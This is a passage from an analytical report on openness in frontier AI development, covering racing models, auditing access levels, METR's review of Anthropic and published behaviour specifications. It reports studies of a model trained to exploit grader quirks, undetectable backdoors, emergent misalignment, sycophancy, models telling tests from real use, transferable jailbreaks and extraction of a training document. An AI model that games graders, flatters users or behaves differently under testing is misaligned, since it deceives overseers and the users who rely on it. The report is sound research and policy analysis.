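- **Exploration.** Researchers and businesses get stronger models. They register and accept monitoring that increases with the model's capability.
- **Frontier.** Only vetted organisations can use the most capable systems, with full records of use, and nobody can download the weights.

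The assessors would consider a system's capability, autonomy, intended use and safety record, and how serious the consequences could be in the field where people use it. They would then assign the system to the highest tier that any of these factors indicates. An AI tutor that can plan and act for long periods without supervision could therefore end up in the frontier tier, even though its developer offers it for education.

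These criteria do not include what people can already get elsewhere. A new model would still go into the frontier tier even if an equally capable one were available to download, and ordinary defenders would have to apply for access to capabilities that attackers can download freely. Commey argues that two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if one has substitutes and the other does not.

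One reason to leave substitutes out, however, is that a tier that becomes more permissive whenever someone publishes a similar model lets the least cautious developer set the standard for everyone, and that standard can slip a little with each release. A compromise might keep the tiers fixed but admit defenders to the higher ones much faster once a substitute is public. Verification would then have to be completed within days and be available to the volunteers who maintain open-source software as well as to large companies.

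## Does sharing designs make the race to advanced AI more dangerous?

Publishing a design can help people misuse it, and it may also change how carefully developers behave. Bostrom argued in 2016 that if several companies are close to building AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, each may skip safety work for fear that another will finish first.

### Bostrom's racing argument

Bostrom was mainly concerned with the prompt publication of algorithms, scientific findings and source code. His argument against this in the last stages before very advanced AI has five steps:

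1. Developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they share algorithms, fewer differences remain, and more developers end up near the front.
2. Some safety work may be possible only when a system is nearly finished, because it depends on how that particular system works.
3. A leader with a small lead can't stop to do this work, or settle for a safer system that performs worse, without letting a rival overtake it.
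4. The more developers there are near the front, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.
5. Openness therefore raises the chance that the first very advanced AI is one its makers can't control.

Suppose the leading laboratory finishes its system and needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. A twelve-month lead gives it enough time, but if its lead is only three months, a less careful rival finishes three months before the safe version is ready. The leader has a similar problem if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

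*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If that is right, a six-month pause would use up most or all of the lead.

The risk also rises with the number of competitors. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty.

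Bostrom thought early openness was much less risky, because research published long before the final stage would have spread by then anyway. That was a reasonable defence of publishing in 2016, but it is weaker now. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. A training method published today could therefore still be in use when the final stage arrives.

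### How much secret methods are worth

Sharing algorithms narrows the gap between developers only if algorithms account for much of that gap. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

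If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. That is expensive, but quite a few companies and governments could manage it, though most of them lack the training recipe. Kaplan's statement therefore supports the first step of Bostrom's argument and helps explain why companies guard their recipes so closely.

However, finding better methods takes computing power as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to:

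(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Doubling computing power alone speeds up progress by about 37%. A company with far more chips could publish last year's methods and still find new ones faster than its rivals. But its rivals would get the results of its experiments without running them. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so he is not claiming that clever ideas have replaced it.

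Secret methods don't seem to keep a company ahead for long. In November 2026, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist looked at an index that combines many capability tests. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length, and it took the lead. Anthropic overtook it after its own rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies benefited from the same technique, large-scale training in reasoning, at different times.

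OpenAI's advantage may have lasted about a year, even though DeepSeek had published a recipe for a reasoning model in January 2025. Turning a published method into a better product may take many months. Openness probably shortens leads by months rather than years, but losing a few months could leave a developer without enough time for a fix that takes six months.

### Would a leader slow down if it could?

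A longer lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time to develop AI more safely. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. In November the evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This fits Bostrom's argument if Anthropic fears being overtaken, but a company that simply wants to win would be expected to do the same.

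In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) give some experimental evidence about how people behave in a race. They analysed 338 participants who competed in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

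The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead, though that result depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

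Sharing a design makes the leader less secure, but it also helps the followers, who may be the most tempted to cut corners. The experiment can't show which effect on safety is larger. Its players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

Close rivals may also restrain each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the better AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. At low risk, both firms race. At intermediate risk, they may settle into either racing or "pacing", in which neither lets its AI get ahead of safety knowledge. At high risk, it is no longer stable for both to race, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never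 did.

In the pacing outcome, a leader sometimes stops to let its rival catch up, and the two then advance together. Firms that are level therefore don't have to race, as long as they recognise the danger. Bostrom's argument is strongest when firms underestimate the danger or expect their rivals to underestimate it.

### Knowing how far rivals have got

A company can reveal how capable its models are without revealing how it built them. Bostrom thought this kind of openness would help governments and the public prepare, but might make the race worse. He took the second possibility from an earlier model of the race that he had worked on with two colleagues.

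*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

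For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Importance of skill and level of enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is always safest here when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't adjust its risks to its position, while a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. But when enmity between the teams is low, it can be safer for both to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own.

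The model also makes it possible to say when sharing designs would be dangerous. If capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, it chooses:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the AI has a 40% chance of being safe. If sharing designs halves the lead, the chance falls to 20%. If sharing also halves the enmity, the chance returns to 40%. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust. By their formula, sharing designs makes the race more dangerous only if it shrinks the lead by a larger proportion than it reduces enmity.

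Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about information because their firms can watch each other and respond. Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly speeds up, but outsiders see its new models only after a delay L. If safety advances at a rate g, as a fraction of the fastest possible development, the firm gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. With g at one half and a six-month delay, the lead equals three months of development at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing can therefore last only if the delay is short enough.

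This fits the situation in 2026 better than a model in which teams choose once and never react. Companies already know roughly how good their rivals' released models are, so they can't be completely ignorant of each other's progress, but they can't see unreleased work. The Anthropic results that Kaplan published included unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 notes that the November model was clearly stronger than the company's best public model.

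Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published the same measure, pretraining loss, two weeks earlier. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text before the later training that makes it an assistant. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A loss curve gives rivals a target but does not show how to reach it.

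### If everyone published everything

Bostrom's argument is about sharing that brings rivals close together but still leaves a prize for whoever takes the last step. Gan (2026) writes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that complete and immediate publication could remove the prize.

Gan calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. For a laboratory in a race, the threshold is:

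Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. The term κ measures how much finishing early improves a laboratory's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three laboratories and Gan's other values, a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. If the three followed a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, 0.25 points would be enough, because they would count the whole danger and gain nothing from beating each other.

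In Gan's example, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. These figures are illustrative and are not forecasts.

If every laboratory published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would advance all of them equally. The threshold would fall to r, and the laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced. The loss of exclusive rewards, which economists usually count as a drawback of openness, makes development safer here.

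Gan accepts that real publication falls short of this. Research is published late, companies keep some of it private, and foreign rivals can read whatever is published. Each of these brings back some reason to race. Partial openness may therefore be the most dangerous arrangement, since it keeps rivals close while letting one of them pull ahead with a secret.

### Secrecy and concentrated power

Secrecy is also dangerous, because it could let a few companies or governments control very powerful AI. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. One of them, Elon Musk, thought the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that campaigns against open models would leave a small number of companies in control of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple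 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing can add to the problem by encouraging secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

Bostrom used a small model to show why secrecy favours large groups. Suppose building advanced AI requires several key ideas, and one researcher has a 10% chance of finding each of them within some period. Ten researchers who pool their work find each idea with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To succeed, a researcher or group needs every idea, so these probabilities multiply:

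| Ideas still to find | One researcher | Ten working together | Advantage of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% | 6.5 times |
| 5 | 0.001% | 12% | About 12,000 times |

If somebody publishes four of the five ideas, the lone researcher's chance of success rises from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The group is still 6.5 times as likely to succeed, but it has ten times as many people, and ten people working separately would now have the same 65% chance that at least one of them finds the last idea. Almost all of the group's advantage came from keeping the earlier ideas to itself.

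Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out computing power. If the last idea needed for advanced AI works only in an enormous training run, whoever owns the chips will win. Sharing algorithms would then tie control of AI more closely to existing wealth and political power. If the last idea needs little computing power, openness could instead let a small group take control with one lucky discovery, an outcome that neither LeCun nor OpenAI's founders wanted.

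It is also unclear whether many AI systems would keep each other in check. Bostrom pointed out that open development makes it easier for laboratories to copy the same code, so their systems might all have the same flaw.

How much to worry about concentrated power also depends on how large an advantage the winner of the race would gain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner is less likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else than people often assume. If that is right, there is less reason to race, and secrecy is less likely to give one company lasting control.

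People with different moral views may disagree even if they accept the same facts. Bostrom gave most weight to the survival of future generations, which favours caution. He accepted that someone concerned mainly with people alive today might prefer a closer race, because it would make it more likely that many people share in the benefits.

Spreading influence over AI doesn't necessarily require publishing designs. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguished four meanings of "democratising": wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, a fairer division of the profits, and a say in how it is governed. Publishing a model helps most with use and development. It doesn't give citizens who can't program any say over what companies build next. Voting, regulation or public ownership could give them that say without the release of a training recipe. But those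 remedies depend on governments that answer to their citizens, and open designs are harder for a bad government to take away.

### Sharing safety methods and goals

Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it didn't reveal too much else. Nobody knows who will build the first very advanced AI, so everyone benefits if even the least careful developer has good safety methods. Outsiders may also be especially useful in safety research, because a company can take much longer to discover that its model is unsafe than to discover that it can't write working code.

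He favoured openness about goals for a different reason. If a company publishes what it wants its AI to do and who will benefit, people can support the projects whose aims they share. Rivals who expect to gain from each other's success also have less reason to neglect safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would reduce enmity without shrinking the leading team's advantage.

Sharing safety methods could make companies bolder. Gan found that making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk in the example from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same pace. But they respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. The faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit, which still leaves the result in favour of sharing.

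Some safety knowledge, such as behaviour specifications, accident reports and safety test results, gives competitors little help in training a better model. Methods that change how a model behaves are harder to separate from the knowledge needed to build a better one. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it then helped turn text predictors into commercially successful chatbots.

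This overlap also has a benefit. A careless company will probably ignore a safety method that slows its model, but it will gladly adopt one that also makes the model more useful. The safety methods most likely to spread without a law are therefore often those that also speed up the race. A developer deciding whether to publish such a method could ask whether rivals would gain more in safety or in capability, and could share it privately with other developers' safety teams if the answer is unclear. If a method has little effect on capability, concern about racing is no reason to keep it secret.

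## What does outside scrutiny find, and how much of a design must it see?

When a developer publishes a safety method, other people can check whether it works. Supporters of openness argue that publishing a whole design likewise lets outsiders find faults that its makers missed or hid.

Outside scrutiny makes people safer only if an outsider with the right skills examines the design, recognises a fault and reports it, and somebody is able to fix it. The fault must also be one that the developer's own staff, or an auditor bound by confidentiality, would not have found and disclosed anyway. How often these conditions are met depends heavily on which parts of the design the outsider can see.

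### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access by what an auditor can examine:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own questions | Run test sets; try to trick the system | Why the system answered as it did |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Search for failures more efficiently | Most of the inner workings |
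| White-box | The weights, and the ability to fine-tune | Mount the strongest attacks; study internal calculations; look for dormant abilities | Where a fault came from |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, training records, internal test results | Trace faults to their causes; judge the developer's decisions | How the model behaves, unless the auditor can also query it |

An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate how each small change to a request would affect the answer, and so work steadily towards a failure instead of guessing. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on open models, then found that the attacks also worked on those two closed models.

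Querying a model can prove that it has a fault, but is a poor way to show that it has none. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of catching it. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for bias. With the weights, the auditor can check whether the model's internal calculations represent a user as conservative or liberal, and can rule out this kind of flattery if they don't.

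Black-box tests still have an advantage over reviews of documents because they examine the finished system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee has since weakened. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

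*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that compared levels of access directly. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, to exploit the quirks of the automatic graders used in training, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim within three days. The fourth could only query the model and failed. One unsuccessful team is not much evidence. The training data also included documents describing the graders' quirks, so the experiment probably shows the value of data more than that of weights.

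### Findings that needed open data or weights

Some faults are visible only in the training data. Casper and colleagues cite a 2023 investigation by David Thiel of Stanford University into LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images. Developers had trained image generators on it, including Stable Diffusion. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known child abuse material and found more than 3,000 suspected cases. The list's makers withdrew it and published a cleaned version the next year. Outsiders can't make the same check when a company keeps its image collection private.

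Open weights also helped researchers find evidence in 2025 that a model had already seen the questions on a test. Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that one of Alibaba's Qwen models improved by about 21 percentage points on a mathematics test when they rewarded its answers at random, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model knew the test from its training, so for *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) they gave it the first 60% of each question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 55% of the time, compared with 4% for a Llama model. On a test published after the model's release, Qwen's rate fell to zero.

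This is strong evidence that the test questions were in the training data. The researchers needed a downloadable model because they had to use the version of Qwen that existed before its developer turned it into a chatbot, and closed services rarely offer that kind of version. They still had to infer what was in the training data because Alibaba has not published it.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports an important finding made without access to the model's weights. The researchers used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. It behaved this way about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Casper and colleagues use the term *de facto white-box access* for arrangements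 that let auditors run any internal test they like without being able to copy the model. OpenAI's service offered a small part of that access.

Explaining the result did require open weights. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in a Qwen model and compared its internal activity during good and bad answers. They found a consistent difference. When they subtracted it from the model's calculations, most of the bad behaviour disappeared, even in copies fine-tuned on other harmful data. A developer could use this knowledge to detect the problem in its own closed models.

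### Do many readers make code safer?

The programmer Eric Raymond argued for public code in 1999 on the grounds that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Nvidia and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter on open weights apply the same reasoning to AI, saying open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

Open-source software has a mixed record with outside scrutiny. The Heartbleed flaw let anyone read parts of a web server's memory, including passwords. It was in OpenSSL, a public program that protected much of the web's traffic, for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Anyone could have read the code, but few people had a reason to read it carefully, and OpenSSL had only one full-time developer at the time.

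In 2024, an attacker who had spent about two years earning trust within the volunteer project behind xz, a compression tool used by many Linux systems, slipped a backdoor into it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to xz before most systems had installed the altered version. The attacker was able to join because the project was open, which also allowed Freund, an outsider, to investigate without asking permission.

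The security researcher Ross Anderson (2002) gave a theoretical reason to expect no overall advantage either way, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*. Suppose a large program has many flaws, and that after testers have spent t hours finding and fixing them, an attacker finds a new one at a rate of K/t per hour, where K is a constant. Now suppose that hiding the code makes everyone λ times slower at finding flaws. The testers' t hours are worth only t/λ, so more flaws remain, but each hour of the attacker's time is worth only 1/λ. The attacker's rate is:

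(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

Publishing code helps both attackers and defenders, and the two effects cancel unless one side gains more. Publication improves security only if defenders gain more, for example because it attracts many more honest readers than criminals. It harms security if the owner would have had plenty of good testers anyway, since they could read the code without its being public.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 are useful evidence because AI has made reading code much less work. PHP is a programming language with public source code, used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

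Supporters of open code can point out that the researchers needed no permission to examine the code, and that PHP had fixes ready before any known mass attack. But every earlier reader of PHP, one of the world's most widely used programs, had missed the flaws. News of them leaked early, and attackers could use AI to study the same public code and the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers within five days.

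Anderson's symmetry fits this case fairly well, since attackers and defenders had access to the same tools. The defenders had an advantage because honest researchers looked first and told the maintainers. Hiding the code might have delayed attackers, but probably less than it once would have, because AI models can also analyse compiled programs. Hiding it would certainly have stopped most of the volunteers.

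### Kerckhoffs's principle

People who defend publication often cite a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system except the key, a short secret that users could easily change.

The principle concerns what designers should rely on for security, not whether they should publish. An army can follow it and still keep its cipher machines locked up as an extra obstacle. The principle also doesn't imply that a published system is secure. It would still be reasonable to publish a cipher so that experts can try to break it, but that relies on the many-readers argument, which holds only if experts actually examine the cipher.

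Kerckhoffs's principle fits AI models badly because they have no key. The owner of a cipher can replace a stolen key, but a developer can't change anything that would stop copied weights from working. The principle therefore gives little support for publishing weights, though it gives some for designing safeguards that still work after their details are stolen. A safeguard that fails as soon as users learn the wording of a chatbot's hidden instructions is a bad one, and testers should assume that attackers know how the filters work.

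### Why weights are harder to read than code

A programmer who wants an application to refuse customers under 18 writes a line that compares the customer's age with 18. A reader can find that line, check it and correct any mistake. A language model has no such line, because its tendency to refuse a request comes from calculations spread over billions of weights, most of which also contribute to many unrelated abilities. Nobody wrote these weights, so they have no comments or sensible names to explain them.

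People who study a model's weights therefore learn mainly by experiment. They change the model's internal activity and see what happens, as Soligo and colleagues did, or train a simple program to detect whether the model represents a particular idea. Casper and colleagues say that these methods are imperfect and that researchers have not managed to analyse a large model thoroughly. Faults are also harder to fix, because further training may suppress the bad behaviour without removing its cause.

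Outside scrutiny also has theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can add a secret trigger that no practical amount of querying will reveal. For one simple type of network, the trigger stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The proof does not cover today's language models at that level of access, but it is a good reason not to treat public inspection as a guarantee.

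Open weights are still valuable to auditors. Tse and colleagues note that outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour and attack the model with the tools real adversaries would use. This is closer to testing a finished product than to examining its design.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Closed developers can let selected outsiders see far more than the public does. The most detailed example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit, wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI doing the research.

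A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and accepted no payment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received, which included measurements of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

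METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On an index of test scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before then, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause.

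Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that evidence had been removed and list the kinds, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

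Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a rival that knew which methods were working could skip many experiments. But Anthropic alone decided what to remove, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Nobody outside the company can tell whether each redaction protected a training method or merely avoided embarrassment. Casper and colleagues suggest having a third party rule on a developer's objections to an auditor's requests, and the same could work for redactions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report.

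The missing evidence matters because the public evidence allows another explanation. The acceleration might come mainly from large-scale training in reasoning, as nostalgebraist suspects. OpenAI had a similar jump in 2024, when AI agents were not yet good enough to explain it. METR may have seen data that settles the question, but its readers cannot check that data.

METR's access uncovered something that querying could not have. Anthropic published a risk report in August and gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated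 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The terms of such reviews vary considerably, even for a single evaluator:

| METR review in 2026 | What METR could use | Who controlled the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May | Internal models with their reasoning visible; non-public evidence | Companies approved which non-public evidence appeared, but could not edit |
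| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores and answers supplied by Anthropic; ten business days of API access | Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR signed off the result |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November | Eleven weeks with internal data and staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say so |

The terms for the four companies come from METR's announcement of its risk report, and the terms for Mythos 5.1 come from METR (2026). "Independent experts tested the model" could describe any of the three.

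Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Even so, METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey.

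Developers often cite the risk of leaks as a reason to limit audits. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work inside the developer's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, or send tests to run on the developer's machines. They also doubt that auditors are the main leak risk, because AI companies constantly recruit each other's employees.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

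OpenAI took a different approach in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. He accepted that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the disclosure as rare transparency from a closed laboratory.

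OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reads the values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about what came next was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options (e^0.99), and the unnamed model's to a choice among 2.1.

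Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At those rates, the loss dropped more in the nine months after February than in the previous four years.

Other outsiders soon offered competing explanations. On the forum LessWrong, gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, starting with a model called Spud in about March. That would produce a sharp bend without AI systems helping with the research. Kaplan noted that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår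 förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a further hypothesis from METR that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain why two indexes of capability show no similar bend.

Critics proposed and attacked explanations within two weeks, as the many-readers argument predicts. But they had only 13 data points and could not repeat the measurement, because the test text belongs to OpenAI. The record reveals much less about OpenAI than METR learned about Anthropic, but anyone can redo the arithmetic. A public summary number and a confidential inspection serve different purposes, and a developer could reasonably offer both.

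### Published behaviour specifications

OpenAI first published its behaviour specification, the Model Spec, in 2024. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026.

Readers can dispute the priorities in these texts. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those instructions above users' wishes, so a reader might object that users get too little protection from the businesses. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its other ethical values, which is a sensible precaution if training may have gone wrong but uncomfortable if the humans are in the wrong. Readers can also notice gaps. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that some specialised models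 don't fully fit, so the public doesn't know what standards apply to those specialised models.

The text of a specification alone can't show that a model behaves as described. Training may fail to teach a rule, or may reward something that conflicts with it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, even though its Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. Users noticed within days just by talking to the model, and OpenAI withdrew the update. But only OpenAI could explain the cause, and it wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

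A specification makes black-box testing more useful because testers can compare the answers with it. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned more than 100 statements from developers' specifications into test questions for 16 models, and had the developers' own models judge the answers. They found compliance gaps of up to 20%. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the specifications themselves. They wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as fairness and profit, and gave them to 12 models. OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec far more often where they disagreed with each other, which suggests that the Spec's wording is contradictory or vague there.

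Querying a model can occasionally show what its developer trained it on. In November 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce long passages of a document about its character and values, and kept the parts that came out the same each time. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained Claude on such a document. This is better evidence that a text was used in training than publication alone, though it doesn't prove that the training succeeded.

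Developers' own test results are weaker evidence than they appear. In one of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany new models, nostalgebraist read that the company runs the same tests repeatedly during training and uses the results to guide it. A model trained this way will pass most of the tests even if it has learned to behave well only in situations resembling them. Outsiders can partly correct for this by using tests that the developer has never used for training. Nostalgebraist could raise this objection only because Anthropic had described its procedure.

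### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The average of 40 out of 100 in Wan and colleagues' latest Transparency Index, from December 2025, hides large differences between companies:

| Range | Companies and scores |
|---|---|
| Above 90 | IBM 95 |
| 60–75 | Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66 |
| 35–46 | Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 |
| 26–32 | DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 |
| Below 20 | Mistral 18, xAI 14, Midjourney 14 |

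IBM publishes the weights of its Granite models, as Meta and Alibaba do with theirs, but IBM scored about three times as high as either company. Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their main models closed, both scored above DeepSeek.

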